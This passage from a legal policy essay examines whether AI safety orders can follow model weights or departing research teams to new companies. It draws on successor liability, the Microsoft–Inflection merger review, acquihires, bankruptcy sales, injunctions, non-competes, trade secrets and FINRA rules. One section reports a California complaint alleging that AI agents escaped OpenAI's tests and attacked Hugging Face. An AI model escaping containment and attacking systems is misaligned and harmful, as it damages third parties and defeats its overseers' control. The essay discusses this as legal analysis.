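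Texas has gone furthest in protecting buyers. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business Organizations Code*, the buyer of a Texas company's property is not responsible for any "liability or obligation" that it has not expressly assumed. Lawyers often describe the statute as abolishing mere continuation and merger in fact. Long explains that it also prevents an implied promise from making the buyer liable, and that a creditor who suspects fraud has to rely on a separate law against fraudulent transfers.

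The word "obligation" is broad enough to include a duty not to train a model, although the reported Texas cases concern debts and injuries. The rule does not apply where another statute expressly provides otherwise. The Texas legislature could therefore make a safety duty pass to the buyer of a developer's assets, but only by saying so explicitly in the safety law.

### How the tests apply to a team that resigns

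Suppose 40 researchers resign from a developer that is under a safety order, take no files, and found a company with new investors. The developer stays in business with its remaining staff. Within 18 months, the new company rebuilds the model the order covers.

The new company has no contract with the developer, so it has not assumed any of the developer's liabilities. It has not issued shares to the developer's owners or received any property from it, which rules out a merger in fact and a fraudulent transfer. It probably isn't a mere continuation even in New York, because the developer still exists and has kept its assets, its name and most of its staff. Continuity of enterprise fits a little better, since courts do consider whether the staff stayed the same. But in those cases the staff came with a business that somebody had bought, and the product line test also requires a purchase.

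In Ray's case the workers' knowledge helped show that the new company could estimate the risk from old ladders. The court did not suggest that a rival would have been liable if it had hired the same workers without buying the factory. Such a rule would have surprised employers, because companies often hire from their competitors.

If some of the 40 had copied the weights, the developer could sue for theft of trade secrets, and a court might treat the copied weights as transferred property. But the developer may not want to sue if its managers disliked the order, and a regulator would need its own legal basis to act.

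Even a new company that meets one of these tests would not necessarily be bound by a regulator's limits, because it can be liable for past harm without having to obey limits on its future conduct. Federal labor law is an exception, since some orders under it bind a company that buys the business. The reasons in Ray's case do not apply well to AI, because insurance can spread the cost of a few broken ladders across thousands of customers but can't make a prohibited model safe to release.

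### Microsoft and Inflection

Competition authorities have a different reason to ask whether a business has moved. They may want to block a company from acquiring a rival, and they can't do so if the parties can call the acquisition something else. In 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority had to decide whether Microsoft had acquired a business when it hired most of another company's staff.

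Inflection was a startup that Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman had founded in 2022. It built its own models and a chatbot called Pi, which it designed to be emotionally intelligent as well as accurate. On March 19, 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and several of their colleagues. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes the arrangements, with the sums of money removed:

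- Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's employees, and almost all of the team accepted.
- Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive license to Inflection's intellectual property, so Inflection could still use it and license it to others.
- Microsoft also paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring.
- Microsoft increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend it.
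- Some of the people Microsoft had hired would help Inflection with engineering for a transitional period.

Microsoft argued that this was recruitment and obviously not the purchase of a business. It said its new employees had resigned one by one, some of their colleagues had stayed or gone elsewhere, and no offer depended on how many other people accepted. It also said that the license only protected the new employees from lawsuits for using what they knew, and that Inflection still owned Pi and all its technology and could do what it liked with them. Microsoft considered hiring from other companies an important part of a free labor market.

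The authority started from the wording of the Enterprise Act 2002, which applies when two "enterprises" come under common ownership or control. The Act defines an enterprise as all or part of the activities of a business. It does not require a separate company, a minimum size or any particular mix of assets, so Inflection's continued existence did not by itself decide whether the Act applied.

The authority next had to distinguish an enterprise from what the UK Supreme Court has called "bare assets". A company that buys desks, leases computers and recruits ten engineers has acquired the means to start a business, but not an existing business. The authority therefore considered whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have by buying the same things separately on the open market. If so, it also had to decide whether the extra value came from their having been combined at Inflection.

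The authority concluded that the employees were worth more together. The team Microsoft received already had projects, priorities and ways of working, so it could start on Microsoft's products immediately. AI technology becomes obsolete quickly unless people keep developing it, so Inflection's existing intellectual property was unlikely to stay competitive without that team. This made the team the core of the business, and acquiring a team with the relevant know-how, "even without further assets", might be enough for the authority to review the deal. The license strengthened this conclusion. Microsoft had also gained access to computing clusters, but the authority said it did not need to rely on that.

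Finally, the authority considered what the team did next. The team worked on Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, instead of Pi, but it was still developing AI products for consumers and following at least part of Inflection's earlier plan. The authority decided that this was enough economic continuity. It gave little weight to the separate job offers because Microsoft made them only after Inflection had agreed to give up its claims.

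The deal also had to be large enough for the authority to review. Inflection's UK revenue was too low to qualify, so the authority used shares of visits to chatbot websites instead. It treated OpenAI's products as Microsoft's and estimated their combined share at 60–70%, to which Inflection added no more than 5%. This was enough to allow a review. But Pi had few users and its features were easy to copy, so the authority found no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition and cleared the deal on September 4, 2024.

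No court has reviewed the reasoning, because Microsoft got clearance. At this early stage, the authority only had to believe that a merger "may" have taken place. The decision is good evidence of how one regulator thinks, but it doesn't settle the law, even in Britain.

It still offers a more useful model for AI than the American tests, because it depends on whether the activity continues. If Microsoft had hired the 700 OpenAI employees who threatened to leave in November 2023, they would almost certainly have continued at least part of OpenAI's work at Microsoft. Delaware's test for "mere continuation" would have been hard to meet, because it depends on the companies having common owners and on only one of them remaining.

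A smaller move of staff would be harder to judge. Inflection lost nearly its whole team, and the authority didn't say how few people could count as an enterprise. Three researchers who understand a new training method might matter more than 200 others, but a rule that treated every hire of three people as a succession would affect most of the industry.

UK merger law requires two enterprises to come under common ownership or control, but when a team leaves to found its own company, no existing business acquires it unless an investor takes control. A safety law could borrow the idea that know-how and continuing activity can make a business, but it would have to drop the requirement for an acquirer. It would also have to specify what happens when a new company counts as the old one, because the only consequence under the Enterprise Act is a competition review.

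### The American debate over acquihires

American technology companies have continued to make similar deals.

| Deal | Reported price | What the larger company received | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | About $14.3 billion | 49% of the company, without votes, and its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, with some of the staff | Scale AI carried on under a new chief executive |
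| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | A non-exclusive license, and the chief executive, Varun Mohan, with some of the researchers | Another startup, Cognition, agreed within days to buy the remaining business |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $17 billion or $20 billion | A non-exclusive license, and the founder, Jonathan Ross, with several executives | Groq still exists |

*US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (Kitson, 2026) gives the lower figure for Groq, a company that designs chips for running AI models. Other reports give the higher one.

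Federal law requires companies to notify the government before large purchases of voting shares or assets. Non-voting shares don't count, and officials have generally not treated a non-exclusive license as an asset purchase. Employees aren't assets a company can sell. Each part of these deals can therefore fall outside the notification rules, even though buying the whole company for the same price would have required a review.

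The government can still investigate a deal that nobody had to report. Under the notification rules, officials must ignore any device the parties used to avoid notification and look at the substance of the deal. On September 9, 2026, the New York Times reported that the Justice Department was examining whether Nvidia had structured its agreement with Groq to escape antitrust scrutiny, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). Stanciuc's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (2026) adds that the inquiry began shortly after the companies announced the deal and that the department has sent Nvidia a formal request for information.

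That inquiry is the latest sign of how seriously American officials take acquihires, though the September reports did not mention a court case. Stanciuc expects the department to have difficulty because antitrust law generally concerns changes of control, and a non-exclusive license doesn't transfer control. Nvidia can point out that Groq still exists and that its engineers are free to work elsewhere. Stanciuc observes that all this can be true even if Groq can no longer compete as it did before.

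The department could seek fines, but it probably won't force Nvidia to undo the deal. Undoing it might not achieve much anyway, because a court can cancel a license but can't order Ross and the others to go back to work at Groq. A regulator that discovers a year later that a restricted team has moved would have the same difficulty, and by then the team might have trained a new model.

The argument that hiring is not an acquisition is strong when people choose their own jobs, because employees do not belong to a company and many leave for better pay or because they dislike a manager. The argument is much weaker when the new employer pays the old one. Microsoft paid Inflection and its shareholders to accept the loss of the team, which companies rarely do when they recruit a few engineers. Such a payment is also easier to prove than a motive, because it appears in contracts and bank records.

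But a safety rule that depended on such payments would be easy to avoid, because the new employer could offer the money directly to the staff. In 2025, Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI and other rivals with enormous pay packages, without needing their employers' agreement. An acquirer has a reason to pay the old company if it wants a license or protection from lawsuits, but a team that needs neither can move without any payment that would serve as evidence.

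### Sales out of bankruptcy

A developer that runs out of money may sell its models through a bankruptcy court. Under section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code, the judge can let a buyer take assets free and clear of other people's interests in them. Many courts interpret those interests to include claims that the buyer is liable as the seller's successor. Buyers pay more for assets that come without lawsuits, and the creditors share the money.

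Campbell describes four lawsuits over fatal crashes of Fairchild-built aircraft in Australia, Ireland and Bolivia. Before the crashes, M7 Aerospace had bought some of Fairchild's assets out of bankruptcy, free and clear. M7 won all four cases without a trial. The courts relied on Illinois's rejection of the product line test and on how little M7 had to do with the aircraft that crashed, so the cases don't show how far the bankruptcy order alone would have protected it.

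The best-known sale of this kind is that of General Motors. The old company filed for bankruptcy on June 1, 2009, and by July 10 it had sold its main business to a new company that the US government largely owned. The sale order protected the new company from most claims against the old one, including claims that it was a successor. But in the contract, the new company agreed to pay for injuries in accidents after the sale, even in cars the old company had made, and to carry out federal recalls of those cars.

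In February 2014 the new General Motors began to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. The switch could slip out of position while someone was driving, shutting off the engine and disabling the airbags. Staff at the old company had known about problems with the switch for years, but the company had not told car owners before the sale. Some owners sued the new company over accidents before July 2009 and over the lost value of their cars. The new company replied that the sale order barred these claims.

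In July 2016 the federal appeals court in New York ruled mostly for the owners. It agreed that the order was broad enough to cover successor claims, but held that enforcing it against owners who had no proper chance to object would deny them due process. The old company had known, or should have known, about the defect, and it had the owners' addresses, so it could have written to them. The court also held that the order did not protect the new company from claims about its own conduct after the sale.

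The ruling allowed the owners to sue, but they still had to prove under state law that the new company was a successor or had done wrong itself. The new General Motors paid far more for its own conduct. In 2015 it agreed to pay $900 million to settle a federal criminal case over hiding the defect from regulators and misleading customers. It had also set up a fund that paid about $595 million for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, and it chose to include accidents from before the sale.

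Under section 30120A of title 49 of the US Code, which Congress enacted in 2012, a car manufacturer that files for Chapter 11 reorganization must still recall and repair defective vehicles. The section also gives the government a priority claim for these duties in the bankruptcy. But it applies to the manufacturer that filed, and it does not mention a company that buys the factory. The new General Motors had to recall the old company's cars because it had agreed to do so. If a later buyer refused to take on this duty, it would stay with the bankrupt seller, which might have little money and no engineers.

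The same gap would appear if a legislature copied the section for AI. A bankrupt developer would still have to keep its model within the limits of a safety order, but a buyer of the weights would not. To prevent that, the law would have to allow the sale only if the buyer accepted the same duties.

A safety order might survive bankruptcy better than a debt, because it limits future conduct. In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court let a bankrupt man escape an order to clean up a waste site because by then the state wanted only money from him. But the Court said he was still bound by the order's ban on further pollution, and that anyone in possession of the site had to obey Ohio's environmental laws. By analogy, a statute that limits what the holder of certain weights may do would bind whoever bought them. An order against one named developer is less certain to bind a buyer, because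 the buyer was never a party to it.

### The tests and the four routes

The table applies each test to the four ways a capability can reach another organization, assuming that departing staff take no files and that the sale takes place outside bankruptcy. In the American rows, "yes" means the new company may have to pay for harm the old one caused. In the UK row, it means the competition authority can review the deal if it is large enough.

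| Test | Staff found a new company | Another company hires the team | The owner sells the assets | An independent rival catches up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | No | Only if the new employer agrees to it | If the buyer agrees to it | No |
| Merger in fact | No | Unlikely, since the old company usually survives | If the seller's owners receive shares in the buyer and the seller closes | No |
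| Mere continuation | No | Unlikely, for the same reason | Often arguable in New York; in Delaware, only with common owners or managers | No |
| Fraud | No, since no property moves | If the deal also moves property in order to escape debts | If the aim is to escape debts | No |
| Continuity of enterprise | Unlikely | Arguable if nearly everyone moves and the deal includes a license | Yes, if the business carries on much as before | No |
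| Product line | No | No, unless the new employer also buys the product business | Yes, for defects in the seller's products, if a model counts as a product | No |
| UK enterprise test | No, unless an existing business gains control of the new company | Yes, if the team carries on its earlier activity | Yes, if the buyer gets more than bare assets | No |

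## Writing duties that reach people who leave

The usual successor tests depend on a sale, so they don't cover a team that resigns and takes only know-how. To bind that team, a drafter has to put a duty on its members or on whoever employs them next. A court order can do this for a few senior people. Contracts, trade secret law and professional regulation can cover others, though lawmakers designed them for different problems.

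### Adding "successors and assigns" to an order

In the 1940s the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces US labor law, routinely addressed its orders to an employer and its "successors and assigns", meaning anyone who took over the business or received its property. One employer, Regal Knitwear, asked the courts to delete the phrase. In *Regal Knitwear Co. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1945), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court let the phrase stay but held that it could not widen the order.

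The order could still bind only the people covered by federal Rule 65(d): the parties, their staff and anyone acting in concert with them, and only if they knew about it. Whether or not the order mentions successors, the rule's reach depends on the buyer's "relations and behavior". It covers a buyer that is only a disguise for the old employer, but generally not one that acts independently. A company that isn't sure whether it is covered can ask the court to clarify.

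Three dissenting justices thought the phrase threatened people over whom the court had no authority and might scare off lawful buyers. In AI, a hospital software company might likewise refuse to buy a harmless transcription model from a developer under a safety order, because its lawyers feared that the order would bind the company too.

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Golden State Bottling Co. v. NLRB* (1973), unanimously upholding an order that the buyer of a business rehire a worker the previous owner had fired and share responsibility for his lost pay. Golden State Bottling fired Kenneth Baker, a soft drink salesman, in 1963 over his union activities, and the Board ordered it to take him back and pay his lost wages. In January 1968, without having taken him back, Golden State sold the business to All American Beverages, an unconnected company that kept the same staff and methods.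 All American said it had not known about the case, but the manager who had fired Baker still ran the plant, and the sale contract had required him to stay.

The Court thought this was fair because a buyer that knows of an order can pay less for the business or make the seller promise to cover the cost. All American had also received a hearing on whether it was a successor. The decision may help a regulator whose target sells its whole business to a company that knows about a safety order. But it is weaker support for most safety orders, which concern future conduct, because the Board required All American only to remedy a past violation. The Board did not order the company to refrain from future violations, since All American had committed none itself.

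Proving that the buyer knew can be difficult. Vision Security, an alarm company, agreed to an injunction that barred it from making false statements to customers of its competitor ADT. A larger company, NorthStar, then bought 8,000 of Vision's customer accounts and hired four of its senior officers and at least 30 of its salespeople. Vision's chief executive became NorthStar's president and received almost 14% of its stock. ADT claimed that NorthStar was using the sales tactics that the injunction forbade.

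In *ADT LLC v. Northstar Alarm Services, LLC* (2017), the Eleventh Circuit held that an injunction against the seller of a business did not bind the buyer, NorthStar. The sale contract had not mentioned the order, and nobody had shown that NorthStar knew of it before the deal. The judges refused to assume that the seller's chief executive had told his new colleagues about it. The deal resembles an AI acquihire. A regulator could avoid having to prove what the acquirer knew by sending the order to any likely acquirer before the deal closes. That might still not be enough, because the trial court also found that NorthStar was an established business with its own sales tactics.

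### Employees who start their own business

Joseph Staff was a salesman for John Staff, whom a court had ordered to stop infringing a patent. Joseph later left, set up his own business and infringed the same patent. The trial judge found that John had played no part in Joseph's infringement but fined Joseph for contempt of court. The Second Circuit reversed the fine in *Alemite Mfg. Corporation v. Staff* (1930). Judge Learned Hand wrote that a court "cannot lawfully enjoin the world at large".

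The order bound John alone, and Hand worried that punishing Joseph under it would condemn him without a hearing. Someone accused of contempt can't argue that the original order was wrong, and can only deny knowing about it or breaking it. The patent owner could still bring a new lawsuit against Joseph, because patent law applies to everyone. But if an AI researcher repeats forbidden work at a new company and no statute prohibits the work, a regulator would have no law to enforce in a second lawsuit.

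Courts make an exception for people who effectively were the old company. Two recent appeals about the same stun guns show whom that exception covers. In 2017 TASER won an injunction barring a competitor, Phazzer Electronics, from selling certain models. Steven Abboud ran Phazzer, although a relative owned it on paper. Diana Robinson answered its phones, shipped stock and dealt with technical questions. After a judge found Phazzer and Abboud in contempt in 2018, Abboud persuaded an acquaintance to form a new company, Phazzer-USA, and Phazzer Electronics closed. Robinson helped the new company order the banned products from Taiwan. In March 2019 it sent a sales email to a retired police officer who consulted for TASER.

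The trial judge convicted both of criminal contempt and sentenced Robinson to three weeks in prison and Abboud to five months. The Eleventh Circuit threw out Robinson's conviction in *United States v. Robinson* (2023) because she no longer worked for Phazzer Electronics when she placed the orders, and she could not have been helping the company because it had stopped operating. But the same court upheld Abboud's conviction in an unpublished decision, *United States v. Steven Abboud* (2024). He had run the old company, directed its defense in TASER's lawsuit and then carried on the same business, so the judges considered him to have already had his day in court.

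According to the Eleventh Circuit, judges deciding whether an injunction binds a former employee look at the person's position in the old company, their part in the lawsuit and how closely the new work resembles the old. Knowing about the injunction and having been a key employee are not enough. An AI developer's chief executive might well meet this test after leaving to continue a forbidden project. The scientist who invented the training method may matter more for rebuilding the model, but probably would not meet the test unless they had also helped direct the company's legal defense.

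Prosecutors might have convicted Robinson on another theory, that she helped Abboud, whom the injunction still bound, but they did not argue it at trial. An order can therefore apply to junior staff who knowingly help a former boss evade it, but not to a group of researchers who leave without anyone it binds. The Second Circuit similarly wrote in *Havens v. James* (2023) that an injunction stops an outsider only from acting for, or assisting, someone it already binds.

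### What careful wording can achieve

Drafters still have some useful choices.

| What the drafter adds | What it gains | Whom or what it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| "Successors and assigns" | A warning to buyers | Anyone whom Rule 65(d) does not already cover |
| The chief executive and research leaders, as parties to the case | Duties that follow them to a new company | The rest of the team |
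| A duty to give the order to staff, investors and possible buyers | Proof that they knew about it | People who know about it but act independently |
| A duty to get approval before selling or licensing the weights | A chance to make the buyer accept the same limits | Resignations |
| A ban on "causing" the forbidden work | Work done through a friend's company | Work by people whom the order does not bind |

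Naming individuals is the most effective of these, but a plaintiff needs a legal claim against each person, for example that a research director personally ordered unlawful tests. Once a named person personally has a duty, any company they form to evade it is in the same position as Mr Horne's company.

Under *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, an order must also describe what it forbids in reasonable detail and without referring to another document, so a federal judge can't simply order a developer to follow its published safety framework. The stun gun order covered the banned model and any device "not colorably different" from it, which stopped Phazzer from making a trivial change and selling the gun under a new name. An AI order needs something similar, such as a ban on any model that passes a particular hacking test, because naming only one model would let the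 developer train a near copy.

A pending California case shows how narrow the list of parties can be. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that July (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that AI agents escaped from OpenAI's tests and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

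The complaint names OpenAI's nonprofit, its operating company and "Does 1-100", placeholders that let the state add defendants it can't yet identify. Suppose the state wins an order against testing such agents without adequate safeguards, and ten researchers then leave and run the same tests at their own startup. California courts, like federal ones, generally do not punish people who share the aims of a party bound by an order but act independently of it. The state could still sue the startup under the same general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. But it would need new evidence and perhaps another year, and the tests could continue until a judge stopped them.

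### What OpenAI promised in 2025

Regulators can sometimes negotiate broader commitments than a court would order. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, a company that can pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, supervise charities and could have challenged the plan in court, but they agreed not to object in return for commitments.

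The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out largely the same terms. The California document is a signed agreement and has more detail. Its main commitments on safety and control are these:

- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
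- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell material assets.
- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, or to moving either headquarters out of the state.

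These commitments are strongest while the business stays within the same organization. If OpenAI moved a project to a new subsidiary, the safety committee would still have authority over it, because the committee oversees the nonprofit and its "controlled affiliates".

The nonprofit could refuse to approve a sale, but the agreement does not require the buyer to accept the safety committee's authority. The agreement has no clause on successors, and its terms apply "only to the Parties", so it would not normally bind a company that bought only the weights. A non-exclusive license like the one Microsoft took from Inflection might not need approval, since it isn't obviously a sale. California would get advance notice of a change of control and could go to court, but it would have no veto. The nonprofit's approval rights last only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board can decide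 to give up.

The agreement has no terms about staff who leave. If 50 researchers resigned to rebuild a model that the safety committee had blocked, the agreement would not bind their new company unless OpenAI controlled it. Although OpenAI could not have made promises on the researchers' behalf, it could have promised to require any buyer or licensee of its most capable weights to accept an equivalent safety review. It could also have promised to tell the state when, say, 20 researchers left for the same employer within six months.

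OpenAI has met at least one deadline. California required a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano on September 9, 2026, about six weeks early. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site, objects that still only two of the 11 directors sit solely on the nonprofit's board. Both attorneys general have reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI breaks the conditions, according to *The end of OpenAI’s nonprofit era*, but they can enforce only what OpenAI agreed to.

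### When a charity's assets change hands

The attorneys general had this leverage because OpenAI began as a charity. A charity must use its property for its stated purpose, and if it closes, what remains normally goes to another charity with a similar purpose. The public usually can't sue to enforce these rules, so the attorney general enforces them. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes the concessions partly as a way to keep charitable assets in use for their intended purpose.

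This duty usually stays with the value of the property, so it usually doesn't follow model weights to a buyer who pays a fair price. Suppose a nonprofit sells a model worth $10 billion to an unconnected company for $10 billion. The buyer can use the model for profit, and the nonprofit must spend the $10 billion on its purpose. If the nonprofit's directors instead sell the model for $1 billion to a company they own, a court can undo the sale or make the buyer hold the model for the nonprofit, because the buyer knew the sale was improper.

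In the 1990s Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, converted to a for-profit business. Regulators made it hand over more than $3 billion to fund two charitable foundations. The public got fair value for the charity's assets, and the insurance business kept operating for profit.

An exchange like that doesn't work as well for safety, because money can't limit what a buyer does with a dangerous model. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, responded to an earlier version of OpenAI's plan by arguing that no amount of money would serve OpenAI's purpose better than control of a leading AI company. It also argued that a transaction that clearly threatened the charitable purpose would not be legally binding, even if disinterested directors had approved it. If courts accept that, an attorney general could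 block an unsafe sale even at a fair price. But charity law covers property, and what a researcher remembers is not the charity's property unless it is a trade secret.

### Contracts that stop people from competing

An employer can try to keep know-how from a rival with a non-compete clause, a promise not to work for or start a competing business for some time after leaving. Most leading American AI developers are in California, which makes these promises void with few exceptions. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's supreme court refused to allow even narrow ones. Since 2024, non-competes signed elsewhere have also been unenforceable in California. The main exception covers an owner who sells a business and promises the buyer not to compete with it. Such a promise could bind a founder who sells their shares, but not ordinary engineers.

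Other places are more permissive of non-competes. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most of them nationwide in 2024, but a Texas court blocked the rule, and the agency dropped its appeal in September 2025. British courts enforce reasonable non-competes. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some UK staff from joining competitors for up to a year while still paying them.

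A one-year non-compete can matter, because the team's methods go out of date during the wait. But it is a poor safety measure, because the employer decides whether to enforce it. A developer that resents a safety order can let a team leave to start a company and perhaps buy that company later. The clause is also far too broad, since it stops a researcher from doing safety work at a rival as well as from rebuilding a banned model.

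California's law voids non-compete contracts, but it does not prevent the legislature from forbidding particular work by statute or requiring a license for it. A safety law could therefore bar people from training a certain kind of model without restoring employers' non-competes.

### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Model weights, training code and the results of failed experiments can all qualify. An employee who takes them can face a lawsuit or prosecution, even in California.

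In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on 14 counts of economic espionage and trade secret theft. While working at Google, Ding had copied more than two thousand pages about the chips and software in its AI data centers to a personal account. Ding was also setting up an AI company in China. Uploads and downloads leave records, so prosecutors could show the jury what Ding had taken and when.

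A case against the company that hires former employees is harder to win, because hiring someone who took files doesn't by itself make the company liable for the theft. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that OpenAI had recruited xAI's staff to obtain secrets, including source code. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint but let xAI amend it. She found that xAI had described misconduct by some of its former employees without showing that OpenAI itself had done anything wrong.

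Federal trade secret law also protects people who leave with nothing but experience. A judge can order someone not to use a secret, but can't keep them out of a new job merely because of what they know. Many researchers who could rebuild a model would be free to try, as long as they relied on general skill and worked out the details again. As with non-competes, the right to sue belongs to the old employer, which may not want to use it.

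### Information that stays under control after a job change

Export rules take a different approach and control the information, whoever the holder works for. Under US regulations, an export includes releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export. For example, an engineer in Texas might explain a controlled chip-making process to a colleague who is an Indian citizen on a work visa. The regulations treat the conversation as an export to India, and the engineer's company may need a license for it. (Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons for this purpose.)

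The duty under deemed-export rules still applies after an engineer changes jobs, even if the engineer copies no files. These rules are therefore the closest existing model for a rule on know-how. But they were never meant to keep a capability within one company. The engineer can explain a controlled process to any number of American citizens, and the controls don't cover published information.

The US government has tried to bring AI models into this system. In January 2025 it added the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the list of controlled technology, but it announced in May that it would rescind the rule. A safety version of these controls would have to restrict sharing with any developer that lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its employees' nationality. That would raise free speech problems, since a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley*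 (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It would also be very hard to enforce, because people can share what they know in conversation without leaving an upload record.

### Counting hires from disciplined firms

American securities regulators faced a problem much like that of the departing AI team. When a brokerage lost its license for high-pressure or dishonest selling, its brokers often moved together to another firm and carried on. Rule 3170 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerages, imposes extra duties on a firm once enough of its brokers have worked at a "disciplined" firm within the past three years. Disciplined firms are mostly those expelled from the industry over their sales practices.

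| Registered brokers at the new firm | Number from disciplined firms that triggers the rule |
|---|---|
| 5 to 9 | 40% or more |
| 10 to 19 | Four or more |
| 20 or more | 20% or more |

The count leaves out anyone who spent 90 days or less at disciplined firms and has no disciplinary history.

Suppose a brokerage has 24 brokers, and four of them came from an expelled firm last year. That is 16.7%, so the rule does not apply. If it hires a fifth, it has five out of 25, or 20%, and the rule applies. The firm then has 60 days to start recording its brokers' phone calls with customers. It must keep recording for three years, review the calls and report to FINRA every quarter. A firm that becomes subject to the rule for the first time can avoid these requirements by cutting staff within 30 days. If it dismisses the fifth broker, it returns to 16.7%, but it can't rehire that person for 180 days.

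FINRA does not have to prove that the new firm bought anything, has the same owners or meant to evade a penalty. It also doesn't have to show that any of the five brokers did anything wrong, as a regulator normally would before banning someone from serving as a director. The rule can be this broad because the brokers keep their jobs and the firm stays in business under closer supervision.

A similar AI rule would fill the gap left by exempting small companies. It could require a startup, whatever its revenue, to publish a safety framework before training if at least 20% of its research staff had worked for a developer under a safety order in the past three years. A startup with 50 researchers, 40 of them from such a developer, would be at 80%. But if the same 40 people joined a company with 1,000 researchers, they would make up only about 4% of the staff, so the rule would need a second trigger,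 perhaps 20 people from the same project. A large company could still hire two or three key scientists without meeting either trigger.

FINRA can count brokers because they must register with FINRA, which keeps their employment records. No such register exists for AI researchers, so a regulator would have to get the figures from companies. Expulsion from the securities industry follows serious misconduct, but a developer might receive a safety order simply because its model is unusually capable, so it would be unfair to treat its former staff as suspects.

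### What these duties cost

A rule on departing staff restricts people who may have done nothing wrong. Someone who has spent ten years training large models may struggle to earn as much doing anything else, and a two-year ban could make their skills obsolete. Even ordinary non-competes affect how freely people change jobs. Michigan began enforcing them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old law. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) found that inventors there then changed jobs about 8% less often, relative to inventors in other states that did not enforce non-competes.

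A legislature can reduce this burden by restricting specific work rather than employment. A researcher could join any company but could not help rebuild the restricted model while the order lasted. But much of the work on one model also improves others, so an engineer who makes training more reliable may not know whether that counts as helping to rebuild the restricted one. The regulator would therefore need to answer such questions quickly, much as a court can clarify an injunction.

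A new duty on people who leave may also deter them from giving warnings, because it would give employers another threat to use. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. Federal trade secret law already protects someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. That exception is too narrow for AI safety, because a dangerous experiment may be legal. A rule on people who leave should also protect confidential reports of serious danger, and only the regulator should be able to enforce the duty.

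The burden that is hardest to avoid falls on people who leave for the sake of safety, as Anthropic's founders did. Exempting them would be nearly useless, since any founder can claim that the new company will be safer. A better approach is to let everyone leave and require the new company to respect the limit that applied to the old one. Founders who sincerely objected to the forbidden work should have little trouble agreeing not to do it.

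People who leave could still face extra paperwork because of their former employer's conduct. FINRA can grant exemptions from its rule in exceptional circumstances, and an AI regulator could do the same for a team that had reported the danger before it left. For most careful teams, the main burden would be writing a safety framework a year or two earlier than the law otherwise requires.

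## Finding and stopping companies that return under a new name

A duty that follows people to their next company works only if a regulator finds that company in time. Tax and insolvency officials have decades of practice at finding phoenix companies, which directors set up to carry on a business without the old company's debts. American road safety officials have a similar problem with trucking companies that register under a new name after inspectors shut them down.

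### Australia's tools against phoenix companies

Australian officials try to identify the director behind a phoenix company, protect the old company's property, recover anything the director has moved, and make the director pay.

Since November 2021, directors of Australian companies have had to prove who they are and obtain a permanent identification number. Before that, the same person could appear as John Smith in one company's records and J. A. Smith in another's, or could register a director who did not exist. The ATO, Australia's tax office, expects the numbers to make it easier to trace a director's companies over time. This should catch someone who starts five companies in ten years under their own name, but not someone who registers a cousin as director and secretly runs the company.

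A 2020 law bans "creditor-defeating dispositions", which are transfers of a company's property at too low a price that keep the property from creditors or significantly delay their access to it. The price is too low if it is below both the market value and the best price the company could reasonably have got. For example, a builder might own trucks worth $300,000 that it could sell in a hurry for $250,000. If the director sells them to a new company for $50,000, and the builder goes into liquidation within a year as a result, a court can undo the sale without proof that the director meant to cheat anyone.

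The job of getting the property back falls to the liquidator, who winds up the failed company and shares out what is left. The liquidator can go to court or ask ASIC, the corporate regulator, to order the property's return. In an early case from 2022, a translation technology company called Intellicomms had sold its business for about $21,000 on the day it went into liquidation. The buyer was a few weeks old, and its director was the sister of Intellicomms's director. A court in Victoria set the sale aside. But liquidators usually take their fees from whatever remains in the company, and a director who has stripped it thoroughly leaves nothing to pay for a lawsuit. (A government fund pays for some of these cases.)

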